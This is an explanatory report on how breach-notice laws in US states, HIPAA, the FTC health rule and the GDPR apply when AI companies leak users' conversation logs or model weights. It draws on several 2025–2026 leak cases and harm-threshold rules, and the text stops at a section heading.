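# Thresholds for Mandatory Disclosure When AI Developers Leak User Data or Model Weights

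## The parts of a breach-notice duty

A breach-notice law requires an organisation that has lost control of certain information to tell somebody about it. If a thief copies a shop's customer file, the shop must write to the customers, often to a state official as well, and sometimes within a fixed number of days. This duty applies after security has failed, while other laws set the security standards themselves. A breach can mean unauthorised access to protected information, or its unauthorised acquisition, loss or disclosure. Legislatures differ on which of these they count, so the same incident may require notice under one law but not another.

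### Where the duty came from

California passed the first such law in September 2002 to combat identity theft, and it took effect on 1 July 2003. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), the California Legislature cites 1,932 identity-theft cases in Los Angeles County in 2000, up 108 per cent in a year, and argues that victims can limit the damage only if they act fast. The duty therefore applied to the information a thief needs to open an account or take money from one: a person's name together with a social security number, a driver's licence or state identity number, or a bank or card number with its access code. *Are "Better" Security Breach Notification Laws Possible?* (Winn, 2009) explains that legislators modelled the law on "community right to know" laws, which were earlier environmental disclosure statutes.

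The Investment Company Institute (2002), which represents investment funds, objected to California's bill, writing to its sponsor that the bill would "neither reduce nor prevent identity theft" and would cost Californians millions of dollars a year. Other states copied the law anyway, and Alabama was the last to do so, in 2018. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, now counts such laws in all fifty states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. Most of them still define personal information more narrowly than the newer general privacy statutes do, which the IAPP traces to the original worry about identity theft.

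In the United States, health care has had a federal breach-notice duty since 2009. The health department's rule, HHS's *Breach Notification for Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), requires hospitals, insurers and other bodies subject to the health privacy law HIPAA to notify patients and the department, and in some cases the press. The act of Congress behind it also led to a parallel rule, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission, for companies that sell personal health records (HHS, *Breach Notification Rule*). The European Union went furthest with its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, whose breach-notice duty applies to organisations in every sector and covers any information about an identifiable person.

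### Conversation logs and model weights

AI developers hold two things that sit awkwardly in laws with this history.

A conversation log is the stored text of a user's exchanges with an AI system, along with uploaded files and metadata such as times and account details. It concerns identifiable people, including the account holder and often a spouse, patient or colleague the account holder was writing about. After a leak, the user can change a password pasted into a chat or have a bank cancel a card, but cannot make a diagnosis or the details of a failing marriage private again. *Optimizing Breach Notification* (Verstraete and Zarsky, 2021) makes the same distinction for leaked data in general, noting that changing a password works but that discrimination and the distress of having lost control of one's information have no easy remedy.

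Model weights are the numbers learned in training that let whoever holds them run the model. They are not information about any particular person. A theft leaves the developer's own file in place, and the stolen copy works just as well. The developer can lock the intruder out of its servers and change every credential, but it cannot recall the copy, so the thief can keep running the model.

Access, acquisition and exfiltration are distinct acts. Access means opening information without permission, whether or not the person keeps any of it, as when a support worker reads a celebrity's chats on the company's own screen. Acquisition means obtaining the information. An engineer who copies a month of conversation logs to a work laptop out of curiosity has acquired them. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights or data out of the developer's control, as when an intruder sends a weights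 file from the developer's servers to a rented machine abroad. The difference between access and exfiltration is especially large for weights, since someone who breaks into an account and queries the model gets its answers but not the model itself.

### One incident, six parts

Nearly all breach-notice laws follow a common template, according to Verstraete and Zarsky, who break it into five design questions: what information is covered, what event triggers notice, who receives it, how quickly, and with what exceptions. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a US consumer group's survey of the fifty states and the District of Columbia, uses fifty questions. Six parts are enough to show how a duty works: the information covered, the event, the threshold, the deadline, the recipient and the penalty. Exceptions are grouped with the part they qualify, so an exemption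 for encrypted files falls under the information covered.

Suppose an AI company discovers on 1 March that an outsider used a stolen staff password to open 400 conversation logs, all belonging to Californians. Each log contains the user's full name and a clinic letter the user had uploaded. The outsider read the logs on screen, and the company finds no sign that anyone saved them.

The company owes no notice under the 2002 list of covered information, because a clinic letter is neither an identity number nor a bank account. The current California statute, as amended by *SB 446* (2025), also covers medical, health-insurance, biometric and genetic data and online logins, so it covers the letters. Other jurisdictions may not, since Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that 24 of its 51 jurisdictions expressly cover medical information and 22 cover biometric identifiers. The California duty would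 not arise if the outsider had taken only encrypted files without the key. If the outsider had taken the company's model weights instead, the list would not cover them, and the other five parts of the duty would not apply. Recent state laws on frontier AI, meaning the very largest models, address that theft through a separate duty.

California's statute covers the letters, but it defines a breach as "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data", and the outsider only read them. The company could argue that no acquisition took place and not disclose the incident. It could not make that argument in Florida, where, Verstraete and Zarsky note, access is enough. A hospital could not make it either, because the current health rule, *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* in the eCFR, the US government's online code, covers improper access and use as well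 as acquisition and disclosure. The rule also presumes a breach, so the hospital must report the incident unless it shows a low probability that anyone compromised the information.

European law is broader still. The EDPB (2025), the board of the EU's data protection authorities, recognises breaches of confidentiality, of integrity (somebody alters the data) and of availability (the organisation destroys the data or loses access to it). Verstraete and Zarsky point out that, as a side effect, counting lost availability may lead a company hit by ransomware to pay at once, so that the interruption ends before it becomes a reportable loss.

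Even a covered event on covered data may not trigger the duty, because many laws add a threshold. A harm test triggers the duty only if the leak is likely enough to cause harm, or the harm would be severe enough. A headcount threshold triggers the duty, or adds a further one, when the leak affects a set number of people. A harm-free duty arises from the leak itself, whether or not harm is likely. If the outsider did download the 400 logs but was a security researcher who deleted them and can prove it, the company might well not have to notify anyone under a harm test. According to DWT's *California*, a law firm's summary, California has no such test, so the company must still write to all 400 users. It would not have to notify the state attorney general, because the duty to send a sample of the notice applies only when more than 500 residents are affected. The GDPR sets harm tests at two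 levels, one for telling the regulator and one for telling individuals, and requires companies to record every breach internally, however trivial.

The next part is the deadline. The 2002 act required notice only "in the most expedient time possible", and 31 of the 51 jurisdictions still use similar wording. California now allows 30 calendar days from discovery, though a company may take longer if the police request a delay or it is still working out the extent of the breach. The company's users should therefore hear by 31 March. A hospital under the federal rule has until 30 April at the latest. Under the GDPR's Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, the regulator should hear within 72 hours where feasible, so by 4 March. That limit may change. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the EU's member states agreed in October 2026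 to seek 96 hours, but they have yet to negotiate the text with the European Parliament.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse looked at California notices from 2020 to 2025 for which it had both a breach date and a notification date, and found that only about a tenth would have met a 30-day limit. That probably overstates the lateness, because the legal deadline runs from discovery and intruders often go unnoticed for months. A company could give notice more than 30 days after the breach and still comply with the statute.

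Who receives the notice determines who can act on it. If a company leaks 400 people's clinic letters and notifies only a state office, those people never learn that a stranger has read them. If it notifies only those people, no official can connect the breach to four others that month that used the same password trick. Most US breach-notice laws require notice to the affected individuals. Thirty-six jurisdictions also require notice to the attorney general or another agency, and 21 run a searchable public portal of the reports.

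The last part is the penalty. In California, if a company says nothing about the logs, any customer injured by its silence can sue for damages, a right that dates from the 2002 act. In all, 24 jurisdictions expressly let individuals sue over a failure to notify. Elsewhere, a user notified four months late depends on the state to act. The GDPR backs its duty with heavy fines. A company deciding on 2 March whether its outsider "acquired" anything will weigh the penalty against the bad press that a notice brings.

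Verstraete and Zarsky remark that choices vary across jurisdictions in a way that looks almost random. They propose first deciding what the notice is for.

### What notice is for, and who needs it

Kesari (2024), in a law-review article on whether breach-notice laws work, focuses on two economic purposes of notice: letting consumers limit the damage and pushing organisations to invest in security. Verstraete and Zarsky add a third, informing regulators and security experts. They also discuss autonomy, the idea that the people affected have a claim to know about a breach even if they can do nothing about it. The first three purposes call for different recipients, content and timing.

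People need to be notified individually and quickly to protect themselves after a breach. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Rationale for data breach notification* bases its whole case on the idea that people must know their information is at risk before they can limit fraud. Advice on what to do next helps them, such as freezing a credit file or changing a reused password, but they may not need the company's name. Schwartz and Janger (2007), in *Notification of Data Security Breaches*, argued that the existing statutes relied too heavily on damaging companies' reputations, and according to Verstraete and Zarsky, they also recommended notices that don't name the company.

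The incentive to invest in security depends on customers, investors and the press learning which company failed and how carelessly, so it requires notice to the public. Speed matters less, because the company is embarrassed whenever the news comes out. The strength of the incentive is disputed. Winn concluded that the laws impose high costs on the few businesses that suffer breaches and give most others only a weak reason to change. The incentive also conflicts with self-protection, because the more a notice harms a company, the more reason it has to decide that the incident did not quite meet the definition, in which case the affected individuals hear nothing.

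Regulators need details that the public would find dull or confusing: which flaw the intruder used, what the intruder took, how long the breach lasted, and ideally which other attempts nearly succeeded. A confidential report, perhaps even an anonymous one, serves this purpose, and Verstraete and Zarsky see little benefit in also telling individuals. They doubt that breach notices can warn other targets in time, because the state offices that receive them work too slowly. They expect the notices to help over years, through better security standards. They cite the legal scholar Derek Bambauer, who expects little gain, arguing that companies already have good reason to share such information voluntarily and that attackers mostly exploit flaws for which a fix already exists. Verstraete and Zarsky tentatively side with the researchers who want a common database of incidents.

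When a conversation log leaks, each of these recipients can use the news. Users can change whatever exposed details can be changed, the public can judge the company, and the regulator can look for a pattern. Notice to affected individuals, the oldest part of the scheme, does not suit stolen weights. The people a thief might harm with the model cannot be identified in advance, and they have no password to reset. If anyone can limit the damage, it is a government or the companies and institutions the thief might attack, and California had neither in mind as a recipient in 2002.

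## Which leaked conversations count as reportable data

Whether a leaked conversation must be reported depends first on which information the law covers. Most US state laws list specific items, such as Social Security numbers, while the GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person. Two US federal rules add health information, but each applies only to certain kinds of company. A conversation log may contain a listed item, health details or neither, and the company holding it often does not know which.

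### State lists and the GDPR

An item on California's list, such as a passport number or a diagnosis, counts only when it leaks with the person's name, and a name alone is not enough. The exception is a username or email address, which counts without a name if it leaks with the password or security answer for the account.

Suppose a woman gives a chatbot her full name and writes about an affair, her debts and her plan to quit her job. If a thief takes that log, the company doesn't have to notify her, because none of those subjects is on California's list of reportable data. It does have to notify her if she also mentions that a doctor is treating her for depression. California's definition of medical information covers a person's past illnesses, the state of her body or mind, and any treatment or diagnosis "by a health care professional". The definition doesn't require the information to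 come from a doctor's files, so her own account of the illness should count. A company might reply that "by a health care professional" limits the whole definition, which would exclude a user who merely suspects she is depressed.

Other states list different information. North Dakota includes a date of birth and a mother's maiden name, which most others omit. In states that do not list medical information, the woman's mention of depression would not affect whether the leak must be reported.

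California's general consumer privacy act defines personal information more broadly than its breach statute does. The act lets people see and delete information that a company could reasonably link to them, directly or indirectly, which includes the evening's chat. The woman can therefore make a company subject to the act delete her conversation, but the breach statute does not require the company to tell her if somebody steals it.

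The GDPR uses its single broad definition for both purposes. A person counts as identifiable if someone could single them out, directly or indirectly, by any means reasonably likely to be used, considering the cost. The woman's chat qualifies even without her surname if an account number, or her job title and town, identifies her. The GDPR also covers what she writes about her husband. It gives extra protection to information on health, sex life, religion, politics and a few other subjects, which affects how serious a leak is, but the definition covers ordinary information too.

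The difficult cases under the GDPR concern logs without names. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered comments that a failed bank's shareholders and creditors had submitted to an EU agency, which replaced the names with codes and passed the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. The court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it. It also held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it, since a recipient with no realistic way to identify the author may be holding anonymous text. The agency, which could match the codes to names, still had to judge its duty to inform people from its own position. Although the case concerned a duty to tell people who receives their data, the same reasoning matters when a company strips names from conversation logs and sends them to a contractor.

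### Health information outside the hospital

HIPAA covers identifiable health information only when it is held by health insurers, most care providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, or contractors working for any of them. It covers a blood test result in a hospital's system, but if the patient pastes that result into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA doesn't cover the chatbot company's copy, because the company is working for the patient and not the hospital. If the hospital hires the same company to run an assistant for its patients, the company becomes a contractor, and HIPAA covers the assistant's logs.

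The Federal Trade Commission's parallel rule for sellers of personal health records, the Health Breach Notification Rule, fills part of this gap. It counts a company's own unauthorised disclosure of data as a breach, even if no one hacked the company. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a prescription-discount service that had shared users' health information with advertisers.

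In 2024 the FTC amended the definitions in its Health Breach Notification Rule to make clear that they cover health apps. Whether the rule applies to a chatbot depends on two of them. First, the company must provide health care services or supplies, which now include any website or app that offers a way to track conditions, medications, symptoms, mental health, sleep, diet and similar matters, or that provides "other health-related services or tools". Second, the product must contain a personal health record, meaning an electronic record of identifiable health information that has the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources and is managed, shared and controlled by or primarily for the individual.

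A chatbot feature built to take in medical records fits both definitions well. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, is a health tool that lets users connect medical records and wellness apps such as Apple Health. It draws on several sources, and the user controls it. The rule does not name chatbots, so a company could contest this, but it would have to explain why a medication-tracking app is a health record while an assistant that reads the same medication list from a hospital portal is not.

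Ordinary chat is harder to classify. A user who pastes a scan report into a general assistant has given it the same kind of information. However, the FTC explained when it amended the rule that a service must offer something that relates more than tangentially to health, and a general-purpose developer would rely on that. The counterargument is that people use general assistants for medical questions, and many assistants can accept files, connect to other services and remember earlier chats, which gives them the technical capacity to combine sources. Under the rule's present wording, the developer probably has the better argument. The result is odd for users, because two copies of the same scan report at the same company could have different legal status depending on which part of the app the user opened.

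### Fireworks AI and Notion, October and November 2026

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 business customers. One was Notion, which makes an online workspace for notes and documents with a built-in assistant, Notion AI. Notion told customers in a notice that it used Fireworks to run some of the models in its product and to classify conversations for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their team uses AI. The classification work gave Fireworks access to users' conversation logs, though many of those users had probably never heard of the company.

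Notion's users heard of the breach a month after it began. Fireworks discovered an intrusion on 6 October, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). In its first bulletin, on 9 October, Fireworks reported access to internal secrets but no sign of leaked account or model data, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). It later found that the intruders had also reached billing records and, for a limited group of customers, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights. On 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's development machines. The next day, they used that access to reach the machines and run a workload that exposed more customer data, which Fireworks detected the same day.

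Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) gives the fullest account of what Notion learned and when. On 2 November, nine days after the second intrusion, Fireworks told Notion that attackers had accessed a small set of data. In an initial analysis, the data appeared to be synthetic test data with no customer information. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next day and deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the attackers might have accessed customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed the final set of accessed data, which included Notion AI conversations. Notion contacted affected customers on 9 November.

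Notion described the logs as "unattributable". The files did not record who wrote each chat or which workspace it came from, and they left out tool call results, the material an assistant fetches from other pages or programs. The early version of the notice applied this description to all the exposed chats, but later accounts apply it less broadly. Infobae reports that it holds for the great majority of affected workspaces, and Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, likewise writes of "most" transcripts. Some workspaces' logs therefore seem to have carried identifying labels.

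The absence of labels also protects people less than it appears to. The stolen files contained the assistant's replies as well as users' messages, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, and a reply can repeat much of what the assistant fetched. The text of a chat may also contain a name or a case number, as Thomas points out in *Notion AI*. Users had also pasted in working credentials. On 11 November Notion revoked keys to its own service found in affected messages, and the next day it warned the companies that had issued other keys found there. Breach-notice laws do not normally provide for warning issuers, though an issuer can often do more about a leaked key than the person who pasted it.

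Notion could evidently match the chats to the people who wrote them, since it worked out which workspaces to contact, and an owner can send members a link to download their own conversations. Under the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*, the logs were therefore personal data for Notion, whether or not they were for Fireworks or the thief. It is less certain whether they fall under state laws that list the types of data covered. The Californian statute would cover a chat only if its text included a name with a listed item, or a username with its password. An access key pasted alone would usually not be covered, however much damage it could do.

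Perhaps the stolen conversations should not have been stored at all. Notion says Fireworks had promised by contract not to retain its data. Fireworks says its services for running models keep nothing by default and that it has found no impact on them. *Notion AIデータ漏洩で法人向けZDRプランでもリスク*, an account from the Japanese news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the Fireworks service Notion used stored data, contrary to the contract, and that customers who had paid for a plan promising zero data retention may be among those affected. According to the same account, Notion's terms excluded Insights from that promise because the feature needs stored conversations to work.

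Uber, also a Fireworks customer, followed the usual state process for its part of the breach. It filed notices with several state attorneys general, including California's, according to Whittaker's *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach*. UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers* says Uber informed 149,346 people, and that the stolen data included names, addresses, dates of birth and driver's licence numbers. California has treated a name with a driver's licence number as reportable data since 2002. Notion has said its own leak affected under 1 per cent of workspaces, which does not show how many people wrote the chats or how many of them live in any given state.

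### Four other leaks

The other leaks from about the past year differ more in what the intruders could link to a person than in how private the content was.

Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports on Chat & Ask AI, an app with more than 50 million users that passes their questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An independent researcher claims to have accessed 300 million messages from over 25 million users through an exposed database. Some of these users reportedly asked for help with suicide. Under a state law that lists the types of data requiring notice, a user's right to notice depends on what they typed, so the company would have to search all 300 million messages for names, diagnoses and logins to determine how many users qualify.

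The data leaked from MyLovely.AI, a site for sexual chat with AI characters, was easier to link to users. It included email addresses and about 113,000 explicit prompts, nearly 70,000 of which can be tied to user IDs, according to Help Net Security's *113,000 explicit prompts from AI girlfriend platform exposed*. The article warns of sextortion and mentions no notice from the company. If the thieves took nothing else, the company would not have to notify its Californian users under the state's breach statute, because an email address without its password is not on the statute's list and a sexual fantasy is not medical information. Under the GDPR, the prompts would be personal data, and many would be specially protected as data about a person's sex life.

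The Hong Kong company behind 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, left a storage folder open to the public. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes over 144,000 conversation logs in it, some with birth dates, contact details and home addresses that users had probably typed in themselves. Cybernews researchers found the folder on 2 August 2026, first contacted the company on 11 August and saw it closed on 8 September. They have no evidence that criminals copied the files, and their article doesn't mention any notice to users. California's list of personal data that triggers mandatory notice doesn't include birth dates or home addresses, although North Dakota's includes a name with a birth date.

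In November 2025, an attacker exported a dataset from the systems of Mixpanel, which supplied web analytics to OpenAI. The leak involved no conversations and affected some users of OpenAI's developer platform and a limited number of ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account IDs. None of these items would trigger mandatory notification under a typical state's list of reportable data. OpenAI still notified the affected users and organisations directly and warned them about phishing.

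The table compares the six leaks under the two kinds of definition. The GDPR entries apply to companies within the law's territorial reach, which for a business outside Europe usually means that it offers its service to people there.

| Leaked data | A list like California's | The GDPR's definition | How the leak came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notion AI conversations held by Fireworks AI | Only chats that contain a name with a listed item, or a full login | Met, since Notion could match chats to authors | Fireworks told Notion, which told workspace owners |
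| Uber drivers' records held by Fireworks AI | Met | Met | Fireworks told Uber, which told drivers and state officials |
| Chat & Ask AI messages | Only chats that contain a name with a listed item, or a full login | Met where a message can be tied to a user | A researcher found an open database |
| MyLovely.AI prompts and email addresses | Probably not met | Met | Posts on a crime forum and the breach-tracking site Have I Been Pwned |
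| 302.ai conversation logs | Only chats that contain a name with a listed item, or a full login | Met for logs with personal details | Cybernews' researchers found an open folder |
| Mixpanel's records of OpenAI users | Not met | Met | Mixpanel told OpenAI, which told users and the public |

HIPAA appears to cover none of the six, since the reports don't show any of the companies acting for a hospital or insurer. The FTC's health rule would cover Chat & Ask AI and 302.ai only on a generous reading of "health-related services or tools".

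OpenAI sent the most direct notice but had lost the least private data. When users' explicit prompts and suicidal messages leaked, outsiders disclosed it. Six cases cannot establish a pattern, and Notion and OpenAI may have given notice because they are larger companies with business customers who would demand to know. But state lists of reportable data do nothing to correct this mismatch between notice and privacy, because they are based on identity numbers and logins, not on how private a text is.

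### Why free text defeats a list

A list of reportable data types works well for a database with labelled columns. If a thief takes a shop's customer table, the shop can find the column headed "card number" and quickly tell which duty applies. The relevant content of a conversation log is in a single text field where users can write anything, so the column headings don't show whether the log contains reportable data.

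*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak, More and colleagues, 2024) measured what people disclose to chatbots, using real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models from public research collections, sorted by the user's task. Personal identifiers appeared in 48 per cent of translation conversations and 16 per cent of code-editing conversations, where a company might not think to look for them. Software for detecting identifiers missed much of the sensitive material, such as detailed sexual preferences and drug habits, because those passages contain no name or number to detect. Many of the users had agreed to let researchers collect their chats in return for free access, so people who believe their chats are private may well disclose more.

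The translation figure reflects a second difficulty, which is that people paste in documents about others, such as a tenant's letter, a colleague's appraisal or a child's school report. A company that leaks the log can write to the account holder but usually has no address for the tenant, who often has more to lose. State lists cover the tenant in principle, because the statutes protect any resident whose data leaks, not only customers. However, the company would first have to notice that the log contains the tenant's data. The same problem arises under the GDPR, which allows a public announcement where individual notice would take disproportionate effort.

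A state list covers a password only when it appears with the username or email address it belongs to. A user asking an assistant to repair a script may paste the password alone and mention the account three messages later, so software that checks each message separately would miss the pair. Passwords are also harder to find than the access keys Notion searched for, because keys often follow a fixed format and a password can be any string.

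Removing names from conversations protects users less than it once did. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested this on transcripts that Anthropic had published of an AI interviewing working professionals, 125 of them scientists. Using widely available language models with web search, Li tried to match 24 of the scientists' interviews to published research and succeeded with six, in some cases identifying the exact person. The sample is small, and scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish their work under their own names. Conversations about private matters, such as a divorce, leave fewer traces to search for.

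In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built sets of online accounts whose true matches they already knew, for example by linking people's posts on the forum Hacker News to their LinkedIn profiles. They then hid the links and had language models recover them. A model extracted clues from the text, searched for candidates and checked the best ones. In the most favourable setting, the method recovered 68 per cent of the true matches, and 90 per cent of the matches it claimed were correct. The best method without language models recovered almost none. Those accounts held many posts each, so a single conversation should be harder to match. But a user who has told an assistant about their job, town and family over several months has supplied a similar amount of material.

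These results matter under the GDPR because whether a nameless log is personal data depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify its author. The law therefore covers more logs as identification gets easier. A company that stripped names from its logs in 2022 and reasonably considered them anonymous may not be able to treat them as anonymous today. Easier identification changes little under a state list, because the statute requires the name itself to leak together with the listed item. If a thief works out the author's name from the text, the company can say that the name never leaked.

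A state could respond by adding "the contents of a conversation with an AI system" to its list of reportable data. The law would then cover conversations about affairs and debts, and companies would not have to search through 300 million messages. But a leaked request for a pancake recipe would also be reportable if the user's name was attached. Whether that is tolerable depends on the other parts of the duty, particularly whether the law also has a harm test.

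### Companies between the model developer and the user

In five of the six cases, the data leaked from a company that had not trained the model. In the sixth, MyLovely.AI, it leaked from the site that ran the service. Breach-notice laws classify such companies by their relation to the data.

California's statute requires a business that owns or licenses the data to notify the people affected, and a business that only maintains the data to notify its owner immediately after discovering the breach. The GDPR similarly distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf and must report any personal data breach to the controller without undue delay. The processor must report even if the risk looks low, because the GDPR leaves that judgement to the controller. Under HIPAA, contractors report to the hospital or insurer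 they work for, and under the FTC's health rule, service providers report to the vendor of the health record.

Notion's case involved one more party than these rules seem to expect. When a company's staff use Notion at work, the GDPR would normally treat their employer as the controller, Notion as the processor and Fireworks as a sub-processor. On that view, Notion did what the law required by contacting workspace owners. The employer must then decide whether to tell the regulator and the staff who wrote the chats. An employee who used the assistant to draft a complaint about a manager therefore depends on the employer to tell them about the leak, and the employer can now find out which staff chats leaked.

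A company whose vendor leaks data knows only what the vendor tells it. Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access to its data at Fireworks, but they never went off because the intruders used Fireworks's own credentials. OpenAI learned that Mixpanel was investigating, but it could not see whose details were in the dataset until it received a copy on 25 November, sixteen days after Mixpanel became aware of the attacker. Notion was in this position twice in one week. A vendor also has less reason than its customer to know what the data contains. Fireworks held conversation logs with the names removed, so it could not easily tell whether any of them contained a Californian's diagnosis, and under a state law that lists reportable data types, its duty to disclose depends on that. The GDPR's broader definition makes a vendor's decision simpler, because it is safest to assume that any text people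 wrote is covered.

The maker of an app such as Chat & Ask AI has the accounts and deals directly with users. Unlike a vendor, it is therefore the owner or controller of its stored conversations and must notify users itself. If the app's database leaks, OpenAI or Google does not have to notify those users, even if they believed they were talking to ChatGPT or Gemini. If the leak came instead from a model developer's logs of the app's traffic, the developer would usually have to notify the app maker, which would then have to notify its users. The developer may have only an account number for the app and no way to reach the users.

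This arrangement is only as reliable as its least reliable company. A small app maker may have no legal staff, may be based outside the states whose residents use it, and may have kept conversations it did not need. The model developer could require by contract that the app report leaks and delete old chats, as business customers routinely require of their vendors. Notion had such a clause with Fireworks, but the conversations were still in storage.

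## Duties triggered by a risk of harm

Many breach-notice laws excuse a company from giving notice if its leak is unlikely to hurt anyone. How often this exception applies depends largely on how the law treats a company that can't tell whether harm is likely. Suppose an intruder had access to a million conversation logs for two weeks, and the company has no record of which ones the intruder opened. The company must give notice if the law requires it unless the company shows that the risk is low, but it may be able to say nothing if the law requires notice only once harm looks likely.

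### HIPAA's move from harm to compromise

The US health department has defined a breach both with and without a risk-of-harm test. In 2009 Congress counted an incident as a breach only if it "compromises the security or privacy" of health information, but it did not define "compromises". The department's definition in the Federal Register (2009) covered only incidents that posed "a significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm to the individual". The hospital or insurer had to assess that risk after each incident. A hospital that leaked only a patient's name and the fact that she had visited might not have to tell her. It probably would have to if the leak also revealed that she had come for cancer treatment or that the place was an addiction clinic.

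The department wanted to match the many state laws that already had a harm test. It also worried that patients who received repeated letters about trivial incidents would panic or stop reading them.

According to the Federal Register's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013), about 60 of the roughly 70 public comments on the harm standard supported it, many of them from care providers, insurers and professional associations. The ten or so critics were mainly members of Congress and consumer groups. Some of them wanted notice after every impermissible disclosure, so that patients could judge the risk for themselves. The Department of Health and Human Services withdrew a draft of the final rule from review in 2010, Bloomberg BNA reported, and did not publish the final version until January 2013.

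The final rule keeps a risk assessment but adds a presumption of breach, so a hospital must now notify unless it demonstrates a "low probability that the protected health information has been compromised". The department added the presumption because some commenters could not tell whether the 2009 rule required notice unless a hospital ruled out significant harm, or only when a hospital could establish such harm. The department also decided that harm to the patient was too subjective, and told hospitals to assess instead whether somebody had compromised the information.

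The department refused to go as far as some critics wanted. It gave the example of a hospital that sends a fax to the wrong doctor's practice, where the doctor calls to say that he has destroyed it. The department argued that requiring a letter to the patient every time something like this happens would cost a great deal and worry people for no reason.

How much the new wording changed is debatable. The rule does not define "compromised", and the department still expects hospitals to consider whether the recipient could use the information against the patient, which is a question about harm. *Summary of the New HIPAA/HITECH Omnibus Regulation*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, predicted that the old and new tests would lead to the same decision in most cases. Where the decisions differ, the presumption is probably the reason, because a company can no longer skip notification just because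 the facts are unclear.

### The four factors

To rebut the presumption, a hospital or its contractor must assess at least the four factors listed in the eCFR. It can also notify without doing the assessment.

The first factor is what the information was and how easily someone could work out whose it was. A list of names, addresses and hospital numbers is identifiable. Whether a list of discharge dates and diagnoses is identifiable depends on how rare the diagnoses are, how small the town is and what else the recipient knows. The 2009 rule exempted data without names and other direct identifiers, as long as it also left out birth dates and zip codes. The department dropped that exemption in 2013, so a company that strips the names from a clinic's conversation logs still has to assess whether someone could identify the patients from the text.

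The second factor is who received the information. If another hospital got it, the probability of compromise may be lower, because HIPAA binds that hospital too. An employer is a worse recipient, because it could identify unnamed staff in a list of treatment dates and diagnoses by matching the dates to its own record of sick days.

Next, the organisation has to find out whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the information, or only had the chance to. If police recover a hospital's stolen laptop and a forensic examination shows that nobody opened the files, the hospital can conclude that nobody acquired them. But it can't delay notice in the hope of recovering the laptop. A patient who opens a letter meant for another patient and tells the hospital has still viewed the information.

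The fourth factor is how far the organisation has reduced the risk since the incident, for instance by getting the recipient to promise in writing to destroy the data. How much the promise reduces the risk depends on who makes it. A hospital may be able to rely on the word of an employee or another care provider, but a stranger's word may not be enough.

HIPAA also exempts three kinds of incident outright, if the organisation can prove that the exemption applies: accidental access by staff acting in good faith and within their authority, accidental disclosure between two people at the same organisation who may both see such information, and disclosure to somebody who could not have kept it. An engineer at a hospital's AI contractor who opens the wrong patient's chat while fixing a fault would probably qualify for the first exemption. The department says this exemption does not cover snooping,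 so an engineer who looked up a neighbour's chats would not qualify.

The FTC issued its parallel rule for sellers of personal health records in the same month of 2009 but did not include a harm test. The maker of a consumer health app may therefore have to tell users about a leak that a hospital could legally decide not to report.

### The GDPR's two levels

Under the GDPR, a company must notify the regulator "unless the personal data breach is unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms (quoted in LexBlog, 2025). Article 34 requires the company to notify the people themselves only if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them.

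Because of how the two duties are worded, uncertainty triggers one but may not trigger the other. A company that has no idea whether harm will follow must tell the regulator, because it can't say that harm is unlikely. If it also can't say that a high risk is likely, it can argue that it need not tell its users. The regulator can disagree and order it to tell them.

Risk under the GDPR depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and the harm need not be financial. The regulation's preamble mentions discrimination, damage to reputation and loss of control over one's personal data. The EDPB's Guidelines 9/2022 advise companies to consider, among other things, how sensitive the data is, how easily someone could identify the people in it, and whether those people are vulnerable, as children and patients often are. The EDPB regards damage as likely when a breach exposes data about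 health, sex life, religion or politics. A company that is still in doubt should notify.

The board's Guidelines 01/2021 apply the tests to eighteen invented cases. In one, an insurance agent receives a faulty spreadsheet and finds he can see the details of two dozen customers who aren't his. He tells the insurer at once, deletes the file and confirms the deletion in writing. He is bound by professional secrecy, and the file held only contact and policy details, so the insurer only has to record the breach internally.

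In another case, a departing employee copies customers' contact details and later uses them to solicit business. The data is not sensitive, but the company can't be sure he will stop there, so it must tell the regulator, though it doesn't have to tell the customers. By contrast, when a thief takes a paper logbook with the names and health data of patients at a drug rehabilitation centre, the centre must tell both the regulator and the patients.

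People may be at high risk even if nobody reads their data. In a fourth case, ransomware locks a hospital's files, and the hospital's records show that the attackers copied nothing. Restoring the files from backups takes two days, and the hospital has to postpone operations during that time. The board concludes that the hospital must notify the regulator and the patients, because the delay endangers the patients.

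None of the eighteen cases involves a chatbot. The closest is probably the logbook case, which involved a private record of people in treatment held by an unknown person.

### Harm tests in US states, Canada and Australia

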